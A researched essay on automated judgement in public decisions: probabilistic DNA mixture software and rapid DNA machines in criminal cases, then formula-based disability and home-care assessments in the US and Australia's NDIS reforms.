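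In the example, TrueAllele, a program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, gave a 98% probability that the minor contributor had the genotype 10,12. About 2.7% of people have that genotype, so the locus gives a likelihood ratio of about 37 instead of 4. The ratios are multiplied across the loci, so modest gains at each one can greatly increase the overall ratio.

If $O$ stands for the observed peaks and $S_j$ for one candidate set of genotypes, the calculation is

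$$LR = \frac{\sum_j P(O \mid S_j)\,P(S_j \mid H_1)}{\sum_j P(O \mid S_j)\,P(S_j \mid H_2)}$$

where $H_1$ says that the suspect contributed and $H_2$ says that an unknown person did instead. Each explanation counts according to how well it fits the peaks and how common its genotypes are.

Dropout shows how much can depend on the model. Suppose that a faint trace from one person has a single peak at some locus, for allele 12, and that the suspect is a 12,15. Either his 15 dropped out or the DNA belongs to someone else. Suppose also that 3% of people are a 12,12, who would always produce this result, and that 28% have one 12 and a different partner. If $d$ is the chance that the partner drops out, then

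$$LR = \frac{d}{0.03 + 0.28d}$$

If $d$ is 20%, the ratio is about 2.3, which slightly favours the suspect as the source. If $d$ is 1%, the ratio for the same peak is about 0.3, which favours somebody else. Someone using a simple manual rule would have to exclude him or ignore the locus. Software can use the locus, but it needs a value for $d$, which comes from a model that developers designed and the laboratory adjusted with its own test samples.

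### The choices that remain

According to *When algorithms testify* (Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski, 2026), more than 100 American laboratories use these programs, and the analyst still oversees the important decisions. STRmix, developed by government scientists in New Zealand and Australia, normally works only with peaks above the laboratory's threshold. If that threshold is too high, the program misses real alleles, and if it is too low, the program may treat an artefact as somebody's DNA. TrueAllele models the background noise and can use much smaller peaks.

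The analyst usually tells the program how many contributors to assume. Adding an unnecessary contributor tends to push the likelihood ratio towards 1, because an extra unknown person can account for almost any peak that the other contributors don't explain.

The program can calculate a ratio for different pairs of propositions, but a person also has to choose the right pair. *Addressing uncertain assumptions in DNA evidence evaluation* notes that the choice can be contentious when it is unclear whether a complainant's DNA is in the mixture or whether the contributors are related. In the Virginia example, 2.7% of unrelated people have the genotype 10,12, but so do about 32% of the full brothers of a man who has it. If the defence says that a brother left the DNA, the ratio at that locus falls from 37 to about 3.

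### One plastic bag, two programs

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a Californian drug possession case in which a laboratory tested DNA from the outside of a plastic drug bag at the defendant's request. STRmix calculated that the peaks in the DNA profile were 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA than if he had. TrueAllele calculated that they were between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable if he had not, depending on the reference population.

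Both results helped the defence, so the prosecutor, advised by Thompson, tried to keep the DNA evidence out. The court held a *Daubert* hearing but never ruled. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and the court accepted the man's plea in March 2023.

Thompson compared the programs locus by locus. He traced the gap to differences in their models, thresholds and estimates of how much of the DNA came from each person, and to what he called an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. He concluded that such figures rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

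Both programs' developers replied that the main cause was simply that the programs had received different data. The laboratory used its normal threshold of 40 rfu for STRmix, while TrueAllele used peaks down to about 10 rfu. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, counted 24 peaks at 14 loci for STRmix and 210 peaks at 21 loci for TrueAllele. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, and his co-authors also denied that the procedure at some loci was ad hoc, and said it came from a validation study.

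The reply from the STRmix side was *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023). One of its authors was John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix who had also criticised the judgment in *R v T*. Both groups reran STRmix on the bag with different settings:

| Threshold | Assumed contributors | How many times more probable if the defendant did not contribute |
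|---|---|---|
| 90 rfu | 2 | 3.35 |
| 40 rfu (original report) | 2 | 24 |
| 25 rfu | 2 | about 125,000 |
| 25 rfu | 3 | 20 |
| 20 rfu | 2 | 30.5 million |
| 10 rfu | 2 | 4.8 million |
| 10 rfu | 3 | 4 |

Perlin, Butt and Wilson produced the figures for 90 and 20 rfu and the larger figure for 10 rfu. Kalafut and colleagues produced the other three reruns, which they described as an academic experiment below the standard of casework.

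The reruns largely support the developers' explanation, since at 25 rfu STRmix came within a factor of about 13 of TrueAllele. But the reruns also support Thompson's broader point, because one program's answers for one bag ranged from about 3 to 30 million. Perlin, Butt and Wilson conclude that more data yield more information, but in their own results, lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and made the result weaker. Two programs that agree after receiving similar data may also both be wrong.

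The assumed number of contributors mattered as much as the threshold. At 10 rfu, assuming three contributors instead of two reduced the likelihood ratio from 4.8 million to 4. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person even at that level, so they had good reason to prefer two. STRmix can also weigh both possibilities, which gave a ratio of about 17,000 at 25 rfu, but that calculation starts by assuming that two and three contributors are equally likely.

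Thompson wanted analysts to repeat such analyses with different thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagreed. They wrote that laboratories set the threshold when validating their instruments, and that an analyst who wants to depart from it often needs the technical leader's approval. They also argued that rerunning the analysis would not show whether the extra peaks are real DNA or artefacts. An analyst could end up with a dozen numbers and no principled way to choose between them, and might be tempted to pick the one that suited a side.

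A single case can't reveal the best threshold; only tests on samples from known people can. But a judge can learn that a figure is sensitive to the threshold without knowing which threshold is best. A laboratory could keep its usual settings for the main result and separately report a few reruns with other settings, as long as it chose those settings before seeing any results.

Thompson also complained that the analyst had reported the end of STRmix's range that most favoured exclusion. Kalafut and colleagues replied that the program did not show users the other end, though the court had both figures. The developers had in effect decided how cautious the analyst's report could be.

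### What the software gained, and who measured it

The most striking evidence for TrueAllele comes from a study by Perlin and colleagues, in which staff from Cybergenetics and Virginia's state laboratory compared the software with manual analysis on mixtures from 72 criminal cases. TrueAllele reported 101 matches. Manual analysis of the same data gave a usable statistic for 81 comparisons under the older method and only 53 under the stricter one. The average match statistic was 113 billion for TrueAllele, 6.68 million for the older manual method and 140 for the stricter one.

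A higher number is an improvement only if the person contributed DNA, and in casework nobody knows that for certain. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the evidence with people who should not match, and reported a false positive rate below 0.005%. But the developer helped run the study and had an obvious interest in the result.

In 2016 PCAST, the presidential council that had criticised other forensic methods, accepted these programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. It wanted more studies by scientists independent of the developers.

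In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), researchers at the US government's standards institute, independently compared STRmix with EuroForMix, a free program, using DNA mixtures from known people. For some two-person mixtures, one program's ratio was more than 1,000 times the other's, and neither program always gave the higher ratio. Kalafut and colleagues point out that the researchers admitted in the same article that they had misused EuroForMix, and gave only partial corrections. The misuse weakens the comparison, but it also shows that specialists can operate such a program wrongly.

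Laboratories can sometimes avoid the statistical problem by separating the cells before they copy the DNA. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (Zhu, Mao and Zhang, 2026) describes a study of sexual assault samples in which one such technique recovered a single person's profile from sperm cells in 96% of samples, compared with 32% for the conventional method. But those samples were well preserved, and the equipment is too expensive for routine use.

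### Access to source code

Defence lawyers have often asked to see the source code that calculates a likelihood ratio, and companies have often refused because it is a trade secret. Most courts have been reluctant to challenge the industry's claims, according to Criminal Legal News.

In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeals court admitted TrueAllele evidence and accepted that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. Three years later, a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code, holding that the defendant, Martell Chubbs, had not shown that he needed it. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against another defendant, John Wakefield, rejecting his argument that the code was in effect a witness against him. That argument is close to Roth's account of machine testimony. Perlin himself had testified at the trial.

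Other judges have been more willing to order disclosure. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the release of code for the Forensic Statistical Tool, which the city's medical examiner had developed. A defence expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations without making this clear to users. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts must be able to examine TrueAllele's code, under an order protecting its secrecy. That seems the better approach, since it addresses the company's main worry and still lets outsiders look for faults.

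But a defendant needs more than the code. Reading STRmix's code could not have shown why the two programs disagreed about the plastic bag, because the laboratory chose the 40 rfu threshold. The reruns showed how much that threshold mattered, and they required the original data and a working copy of the program.

In 2016 the judge in *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder case, excluded a STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program. The judge could decide this without understanding the mathematics or reading any code. STRmix had given a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of the suspect's DNA being in scrapings from the victim's fingernails. Kalafut and colleagues quote an email in which Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. The defendant was acquitted.

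### A profile in two hours

Rapid DNA machines go further, because for some samples they interpret the peaks without anyone reading them. After an arrest, a police officer can put a mouth swab into a machine that produces a profile in one to two hours. The profile then goes into CODIS, the FBI's system of DNA databases.

Mouth swabs suit automation because they contain plenty of DNA from one known person, and if the machine fails, the officer can take another swab. Forensic Magazine's *FBI Pilots Rapid DNA at Booking Stations, ID's Challenges for Crime Scenes* reports that 83% of samples succeeded in 2020 trials in four states. The FBI's *Guide to All Things Rapid DNA* (2026) says machines produce a full profile from 85–90% of mouth swabs.

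A bloodstain at a crime scene may be the only one, and it may contain little DNA or come from more than one person. *Utilizing DNA analysis to combat the world wide plague* describes an early field trial in Costa Rica and Nepal. Investigators got full profiles from 18 of 19 mouth swabs, but from only 7 of 31 swabs taken from objects such as bottles and cigarette ends. The technology has improved since, but it still works best on samples with plenty of DNA.

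Police may test a duplicate swab from a crime scene to get quick leads, but the FBI's standards of July 2025 set stricter conditions for searching CODIS with the result. An accredited laboratory must supervise the machine, and qualified staff must first make two independent assessments of the profile that agree. The FBI's accompanying guidance (2025) warns that the machines are less sensitive than standard laboratory methods and more prone to dropout, which makes mixtures difficult to interpret. It lists guns, car door handles and drug bags among the items that may be unsuitable. By that advice, the bag in Thompson's case should have gone to a laboratory.

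In May 2026 the FBI had not yet approved any cartridge (the disposable unit that holds the sample and chemicals) for crime-scene use, but it approved one from Thermo Fisher later that year. HSToday's *FBI Approves Thermo Fisher Scientific's Rapid DNA Crime Scene Profiles*, which relies largely on the company's account, reports that an analyst must still review the results. Nott's *FBI Approves Rapid DNA Workflow for CODIS* says that mixtures, badly degraded remains and traces from a brief touch are less likely to qualify.

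*Results of the 2023 Rapid DNA Multi-Laboratory Study* (Romsos, Moreno and Hares, 2024), the main test of that cartridge, could not have justified removing the analyst, because people interpreted every result by hand. Six laboratories received identical samples, with amounts of DNA ranging from 0.025 to 102.4 nanograms. The study tested how well the machine copies and measures DNA, but not whether it could read difficult peaks correctly by itself.

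The analyst's role may not last. Under the FBI guidance, if the agency approves an automated system for crime scenes, a sample from one person that raises no warning flags will not need an analyst's interpretation. If the system flags a problem at any locus, an analyst will have to check the whole profile. This safeguard will depend on how reliably the system detects problems, since a mixture misclassified as one person's DNA might raise no flag.

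### Speed, and the sample that runs out

A Dutch field experiment suggests that keeping the analyst adds little time. In *Introducing a Rapid DNA Analysis Procedure for Crime Scene Samples*, de Roo, Mapes and colleagues (2023) followed 47 cases in which police took a rapid DNA machine to the scene or a nearby station, and 50 that went through the normal process. Identifying someone through a database match took an average of two days with the machine and 66 without it.

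The machine took two to two and a half hours. It sent the data to the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where experts interpreted the profiles and reported back in about an hour and a half. In the normal process, police took 29 days on average to select the traces and another 16 to send them to the laboratory. Most of the delay did not come from expert judgement, and better organisation could have removed much of it without a new machine.

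The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers picked the ordinary cases from an earlier period and more of them involved serious crimes. The machine also had clear limits. It was mainly suitable for visible bloodstains from one person, and did much less well with saliva. (That model is now obsolete.)

Rapid machines can use up everything an officer puts into them. Suppose a laboratory could get a profile from 90 of 100 stains, and a machine from only 60 of those 90. If officers put each whole stain into the machine, they would lose 30 profiles that the laboratory could have recovered, and the defence could not retest any of the 100 stains. The Dutch researchers avoided this by collecting each trace, except cigarette ends, on a swab that splits in two and sending half to the laboratory. The FBI guidance recommends similar precautions and collecting both samples at the same time, since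 a second swab of the same stain may pick up too little DNA for the machine.

People at the scene now help decide whether a stain is good enough for the machine, and they usually know less about DNA than laboratory analysts. In *Decision-making at the crime scene*, Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot (2026) reviewed 32 studies of how investigators work and found that handbooks and guidelines had paid little attention to the expectations that shape what investigators notice. They also warned that an early result could influence where investigators look next and which traces they collect. An officer who gets a name within two hours might stop searching too soon and leave behind traces that can't be tested later.

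### Who can answer for the settings

Automation has removed some judgements altogether. When a mouth swab passes an approved machine's checks, nobody decides which peaks are real. Mixture software can also work out the likely genotypes before anyone compares them with the suspect's. This protects against contextual bias, because an examiner has less chance to see the suspect's profile and then explain away a peak that doesn't fit it.

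Other judgements have moved to people who work further from the case. Developers decide how to model dropout and which figures the program displays. Laboratory managers choose thresholds when they validate the equipment. *Modified Rapid DNA Analysis Internal Validation Module for Forensic Samples*, a 2026 draft from the FBI's DNA advisory group, SWGDAM, would make laboratories test the settings that determine which peaks count as alleles. These people can choose more carefully than an analyst with a queue of cases, and they don't know which suspect a setting will help. But if they choose badly, the same mistake affects every case.

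A court can still question these choices if it hears from the right person. The analyst may only be able to say that she followed the procedure, but the laboratory's technical leader can explain why the threshold is 40 rfu. The validation records should show whether anyone tested it on samples as faint as the one in dispute. The other side also needs someone who can rerun the program, which is harder for a defendant with little money. In the Californian case, the developers published their reruns only after the man had pleaded.

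## What is gained and lost when rules replace expert assessments of disability

Disability agencies have replaced expert judgement with tables and formulas. The United States did this for decisions about jobs in 1978, Arkansas did it for home care in 2016, and Australia is preparing to do it for a scheme with about 774,000 participants. A laboratory can test its DNA software on samples from known people, but disability agencies have no comparable test for their decisions.

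### A table instead of a vocational expert

US Social Security pays disability benefits to people who can do neither their old job nor any other kind of work that exists in the national economy. Whether there is a vacancy nearby or anyone would hire them doesn't matter. Until 1978, after the judge at a hearing had established what a claimant could still do, the agency relied on a vocational expert to testify about whether other jobs existed for such a person. Critics complained that these experts treated similar claimants differently, although much of their testimony came from standard guides.

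The agency then replaced much of this testimony with its official tables, which give a result for each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work history.

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tables. It reasoned that the agency has to hear evidence about what a particular claimant can still do, because that varies from person to person. But which jobs exist for people with given abilities doesn't depend on the claimant, so the agency can settle that question once, in a public rule, as fairly as by calling an expert to every hearing. The agency received about 2.3 million disability claims in 1981, and more than a quarter of a million needed a hearing.

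This is a good argument for replacing the expert on the second question. If two experts disagree about whether light unskilled jobs exist in large numbers, at least one of them is wrong, and the tables removed that source of inconsistency. The tables also let claimants find out before the hearing which facts would decide the case.

### Turning fifty

For people who have a limited education but can read and write, and who have done only unskilled work, part of the tables works like this:

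| Age | Heaviest work the person can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45–49 | Sedentary | Not disabled |
| 50–54 | Sedentary | Disabled |
| 50–54 | Light | Not disabled |
| 55 or over | Light | Disabled |

Sedentary work means mostly sitting and lifting no more than 10 pounds. Light work means lifting up to 20 pounds, usually with a good deal of standing or walking.

A hypothetical cleaner, Rosa, left school early and has a back injury that limits her to sedentary work. At 49 she fits the first row and the agency refuses her claim. On her fiftieth birthday she moves to the second row and qualifies, although neither her back nor the job market has changed since the day before. The tables are based on the assumption that older people find it harder to adapt to new work, which is reasonable on average, but nobody's ability to adapt drops sharply in a day.

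Something similar happened to Michael Biestek, a former construction worker whose case reached the Supreme Court in 2019. A hearing judge found him disabled from the month he turned 50, but not before. For the earlier years, the judge relied on a vocational expert who said that the country had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. Her figures came partly from her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were in confidential client files. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that her refusal did not automatically make her evidence inadequate. Biestek's lawyer could read the tables, which may be crude, but could not read the expert's surveys.

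The most obvious mistakes from a table with cut-offs occur close to the cut-offs, which helps the agency find them. Under its regulations, judges will not apply the age bands "mechanically in a borderline situation". If a claimant is within a few months of an older band, and the older band would change the result, the judge considers using it. This would help Rosa at 49 years and 10 months more than it would help someone a year younger with the same injury. An appeals court had already found the age bands arbitrary in another case, but Campbell's case did not raise that point.

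### When the expert comes back

The tables bind the judge only when a row describes the claimant accurately. People with certain very severe conditions qualify without reaching the tables. Others fall between two rows, perhaps because they can lift 20 pounds but can't stand for long. Many have problems that the rows don't measure, such as depression, poor eyesight or hands that can't grip. When no row fits, the tables serve at most as a guide, and the judge will often call a vocational expert.

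These exceptions are a more disciplined version of the one in Meehl's broken-leg example. The regulations describe the kinds of fact that justify departing from the table, rather than letting a judge override it on a hunch, but someone still has to notice those facts.

Carmen Campbell was a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a bad back, little education and limited English, and she had no lawyer. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work". Another said she could lift only up to 10 pounds. At her age, she would get benefits if she could do only sedentary work but not if she could do light work, so the case depended on whether she could lift more than 10 pounds. The hearing judge dismissed the second doctor's report as "without basis". When Campbell told him that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, he remarked that she had stood up several times, and he never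 asked how she did her shopping.

Campbell applied again, and the agency found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the first judge had not explored. Her condition may have worsened, although Justice Brennan noted that the evidence seemed similar. If the first decision was wrong, the error was in the judge's finding about her ability to lift. That finding was doubtful, but applying the table to it produced a definite refusal.

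A vocational expert would normally name some jobs the claimant could do, but the table did not. A hotel maid can explain why she couldn't pack boxes all day more easily than she can dispute a category called "light work", so the appeals court had wanted the agency to mention a few suitable jobs at the hearing. The Supreme Court thought that this would defeat the purpose of the tables. Justice Marshall disagreed, and he seems right that the burden would have been small, since the agency could have picked a few examples from about 1,600 types of light work.

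Tables go out of date, but so do the sources that experts use. Vocational experts still draw on the standard American directory of occupations, which was last revised in 1991. In 2024 the Social Security Administration told its staff to stop relying on more than a hundred obsolete jobs in the directory when refusing claims.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas used a formula to decide what a particular person needs, the kind of question the justices had reserved for individual evidence. Its Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) pays carers to help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as dressing, eating and getting out of bed. Nurses used to visit each person and decide how many hours of care to allow. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the limit had been 56 hours a week for younger people and 48 for the elderly.

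From January 2016, a formula set the hours of care, though nurses still asked the questions and typed in the answers. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, says that federal officials had approved the programme's new version on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool". *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that the state also argued that nurses' discretion had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. People who received care replied that the state had shown no evidence of this.

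The formula came from InterRAI, a non-profit group of health researchers. Nearly half of US states use its tools. The formula uses about 60 of the many answers that the nurse records to sort people into categories with a kind of flowchart. Each category has a fixed number of hours.

Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy, and the state paid his mother to provide care. The formula cut his hours of care from 56 a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, report that the family reluctantly began to consider a nursing home. Other people said that they had gone without food or had to stay in soiled clothes.

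About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme lost hours, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the lawsuits. State officials said that a substantial share had gained hours, but Lecher reports that their opponents had seen no data on this. If the officials were right, the formula may have corrected some mistakes by nurses who had allowed too few hours. People whose hours went up would have had no reason to call a lawyer, so the lawsuits are a poor guide to how many people gained.

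### What the nurses could not see

Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who led those lawsuits, kept a list of "algorithmic absurdities". In one case, an assessor had correctly recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. On some questions, scoring three instead of four could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. Unlike the Social Security tables, the system had no borderline rule that let a nurse correct this. De Liban says that when clients asked what had happened, nurses told them it was the computer.

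De Liban also found people whose scores varied wildly between assessments although their condition was the same. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who leads InterRAI, said that studies suggest this is rare. The formula stopped nurses from allowing different hours for the same answers, but if De Liban is right, hours could still vary because nurses could record different answers for the same person.

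The worst errors were discovered by accident. Fries was explaining the system in court when De Liban asked whether he could work out the category for Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old plaintiff. Fries went through her answers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the system had been using the wrong calculation for her, and the state restored her hours.

The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that omitted diabetes problems. Fries later reported that this had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries, which would be roughly 1,500 people in a programme of 8,000. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version and the choice between the two was marginal. Nobody defended the vendor's second fault, which was to code cerebral palsy incorrectly. This produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

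Appeals had not revealed any of this. Of 196 people who appealed before the federal ruling, nine won, most of them on procedural grounds with Legal Aid's help. A person can't argue that software has miscoded her illness if neither she nor the agency knows how it is coded, so the failure of more than 95% of appeals doesn't show that the formula was right that often. In internal emails, some officials suggested that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to object.

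The formula made one kind of repair easier, because the state could in principle search its records and identify everyone the cerebral palsy error had affected.

### The Ledgerwood ruling

In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the state had not properly told people why their hours had changed (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). Brown and colleagues explain that the state then had to refer to the relevant answers, the person's category and the formula, but did not have to give everyone a general explanation of how the formula worked. The state improved its letters and resumed using the formula. Tammy Dobbs, another woman with cerebral palsy, got her hours back after the ruling but later lost them again, although the state explained the second cut better.

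Ledgerwood and six others therefore sued in a state court, this time over how the state had adopted the formula. State law required an agency to announce a new rule and let the public comment on it. The agency had announced changes to the programme without mentioning that a formula would replace the nurses' judgement. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the judges found the plaintiffs likely to win and agreed that the cuts would do them irreparable harm. The plaintiffs also did not have to finish the agency's own appeals process first.

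The following May a lower court barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Four days later the agency issued an emergency rule so it could keep using the formula. The court blocked that rule too and held the agency in contempt, although Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) reports that the state's Supreme Court later reversed the contempt finding.

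The courts in Ledgerwood ruled on Arkansas's failure to announce its formula correctly, not on whether the formula allocated care well, although the case is often described as a victory over an algorithm. The state could have kept the same formula if it had announced it correctly. The failure still mattered, because it denied the public a chance to test the facts behind the formula before it took effect. The justices had accepted the Social Security tables partly because the public had been given that chance. When Arkansas finally asked for comments in 2018, the response was so critical that the state overhauled the formula, and legislators soon forced the agency to abandon it.

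The victory also had a downside for people waiting to enrol. Officials told the Democrat-Gazette that federal guidance and the court's ruling meant they could not enrol anyone. In 2018 they had 870 unprocessed applications, and another 1,360 people were due for an annual assessment.

A simple rule that nobody checks can do as much damage as a complicated one. The state's new system was less complex, but it found about 30% of existing beneficiaries ineligible for any care, according to De Liban, quoted in The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). Many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that the agency also promised changes to prevent improper cuts.

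### How much is a category worth?

Fries thinks Arkansas handled the change badly. He had advised the state to phase in the new hours or exempt people already receiving care, and he also suggests letting staff adjust the results. But he defends the tool itself, because it lets officials divide limited money on a basis supported by research.

That defence covers only part of the calculation. InterRAI's research concerns how much care people in one category need relative to those in another, and the state decides how many hours that comes to. If $w$ is the weight of a person's category and $b$ is the number of hours that the state allows for a weight of one, the person receives

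$$h = w \times b$$

hours. Take an invented version with weights of 1, 2 and 4. If $b$ is 14, the three categories receive 14, 28 and 56 hours. If the state lowers $b$ to 8, they receive 8, 16 and 32. The people with the greatest needs still get the most, so a study of whether the tool ranks people correctly would find nothing wrong. Yet someone in the top category has lost 24 hours a week, the same as Ledgerwood.

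A nurse with discretion could also face pressure to save money, but she would have to tell a particular person that he needed less help than last year. A change to $b$ cuts everyone's hours without anyone having to say that. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) describes such formulas as a dial that states can turn to control spending. Minutes that the authors obtained from Nebraska show consultants offering to adjust a formula so that fewer of the people already enrolled would qualify. The authors also applied five states' eligibility formulas to the same person. The results differed significantly even though the states were applying the same federal requirement, so the person's care depended on where she lived despite each formula being consistent.

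Osman and colleagues conclude that campaigners should fight for universal home care instead of fairer formulas. But the people running a universal programme would still have to choose whether a nurse or a formula determines if someone needs 20 hours of care or 50.

In Idaho, the research was missing as well. The state built its own formula for setting disabled people's care budgets, using only 733 of 3,512 records because the rest were incomplete or unreliable. It did not update the costs each year as it was supposed to, and it refused to disclose the formula. One man's annual budget fell from $52,000 to $28,000 over five years. People could appeal, but a lawyer for the claimants told Lecher that the officials who heard appeals thought they lacked the "authority" and "expertise" to question the result. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process.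 This went further than either Arkansas ruling because the judge condemned the formula itself.

Missouri found problems with its new eligibility formula before using it. In 2018 the state published a draft, and outsiders calculated that more than half of the people receiving care would lose it. The state then changed the formula. Some people still lost care, but far fewer than would have under the draft.

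### Australia's new assessments

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care, therapy and help getting out of the house. Until now, participants have typically gathered reports from occupational therapists, psychologists and other clinicians to show what they need. A planner at the agency reads the reports and decides which supports are "reasonable and necessary". A participant who disagrees can ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, which can make a fresh decision on the evidence.

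A 2024 law created a new kind of plan, with a budget based on an assessment of the person's support needs. The agency has chosen an interview called the I-CAN (Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs). A trained assessor talks to the participant, usually for some hours, about areas such as mobility, self-care, communication and health, and rates how often the person needs help in each area and how much. The agency intends to combine these ratings with information about the person's home and circumstances, then apply a set method to produce a budget. The participant could spend much of it flexibly, without the agency approving each item.

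People would no longer have to collect clinicians' reports to prove their general level of need. Specialists would still help answer specific questions, such as whether someone needs a modified bathroom.

This design is closer to the American tables than to Arkansas, at least on paper. A person establishes the individual facts in a long conversation, and a rule converts them into a result. But the American rule resolves a question about the job market, which is the same for everyone. The Australian rule has to determine how much money a particular set of needs requires, and two people with the same ratings may need different amounts because, for example, one lives with a healthy partner and the other with a mother of 80.

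### What Parliament has passed

Much of the argument in Australia has been about plans that are not in any law, so it helps to start with those that are. Parliament passed the latest amendments in August 2026. They include the following:

- The new kind of plan will begin on 1 April 2027. The agency had originally aimed for the middle of 2026.
- The agency may automate decisions. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that the law includes protections and requirements for how it does so.
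- From 1 January 2028, a standardised assessment of what people can do will determine who may join the scheme.
- An independent review, due to start in October 2027, must examine how the amendments have affected matters such as participants' support and their rights of appeal.

Existing arrangements continue in the meantime, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*. The power to automate takes effect first, a week after royal assent.

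The third change is partly a move away from a fixed rule. The agency currently keeps lists of diagnoses that are likely to qualify someone. Such lists are quick and predictable, but they treat people with the same diagnosis alike even if one of them needs much more help. An assessment could distinguish between them. Its effect will depend on the threshold, which the government will set after advice from a technical group.

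The government's last amendments, moved in the Senate on 18 August, added several safeguards, none of which concerns automated decisions. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) sets them out. If someone asks for a reassessment and the agency doesn't answer within 90 days, the request counts as refused, so the person can appeal. People who need care around the clock can ask the agency to restore funding lost to a general cut. When deciding whether a support is necessary, the agency must also consider the harm to family carers if it refuses.

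These safeguards mostly help people whose circumstances change or who lose money in a general cut. A participant can request an early reassessment only if her abilities, needs or living arrangements have changed significantly and for the long term. If they haven't changed but the first interview led to an inaccurate assessment, she has to challenge the plan itself.

### The leaked plans and the tribunal

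The most disputed part of the reform is what such a challenge could achieve. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported leaked plans under which a computer program would generate each budget and the agency's staff would have no discretion to change it. The tribunal would no longer be able to alter a plan or restore funding, and could only send the case back for another assessment.

These were plans for a system then due to start in 2026, and the details may change before April 2027. But the limit on the tribunal follows from the design. If the law requires the budget to come from an assessment by a set method, a tribunal that disagrees with the result can't substitute a figure that seems fairer, because it needs a new assessment to put into the method.

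A tribunal that can only order new interviews could correct an assessor's mistakes but not a flaw in the method. Suppose an assessor recorded that a man can cook for himself, when in fact he leaves the gas on. A second interview could correct that. Campbell had this kind of problem. Now suppose the assessor recorded everything correctly, but the method allows too little for people who live two hours from the nearest carer. A second interview would produce the same ratings and the same budget. This is closer to the situation of the people in Idaho whose appeals went to officials who couldn't question the formula.

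### The government's case

The government argues that the current system is inconsistent and requires too much paperwork, and that some clinicians' reports are too long for planners to read properly. The complaint about length is worth taking seriously because an expert's report is of little use if the person deciding the case reads only the summary. Reports also cost money, so a family that can pay for several has an advantage over one that can't. A free interview covering the same topics for everyone could be fairer to people who have never seen a private therapist.

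An independent review of the scheme in 2023 also called for more consistent assessments. The Australian Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) quotes the researcher Georgia van Toorn, who welcomes the move towards assessing needs, provided the tools are sound and support the expertise of professionals.

Ministers deny that the I-CAN is an algorithm. This is a fair description of the interview, since a person asks the questions and uses judgement in rating the answers. But critics are mainly concerned about the step after the interview, which is a fixed procedure if a set method produces the budget. Seeing that method would help a participant more than winning the argument over whether to call it an algorithm.

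### The critics' case

Critics worry first about what a single interview will miss. An occupational therapist who has visited someone for two years may have watched him try to cook, and may know that he claims he can manage because he is ashamed that he can't. People with some intellectual disabilities tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Someone with a mental illness that comes and goes may be interviewed in a good month. A trained assessor can probe for these problems, but she has only a few hours, and she may know to look for them only if she has read the therapist's report.

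This is a clear example of task-relevant context, but the therapist isn't a neutral source, since she may be selling the therapy that her report recommends. As a compromise, clinicians could report what they have seen without recommending an amount of funding. A single page saying that a man has twice left the gas on would be easy to read, and an interview could not easily provide the same information.

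The second worry is that spending targets could influence who qualifies. The government wants to bring projected annual spending down from more than A$70 billion to about A$55 billion by 2030. It expects the scheme to have around 600,000 participants by the end of the decade, compared with more than 900,000 without the changes. The scheme had been growing fast, and a government is entitled to set a budget, but ministers announced the expected number of participants before anyone had set the threshold for joining. If 700,000 people meet the first threshold, there will be pressure to raise it, regardless of the evidence about who needs help.

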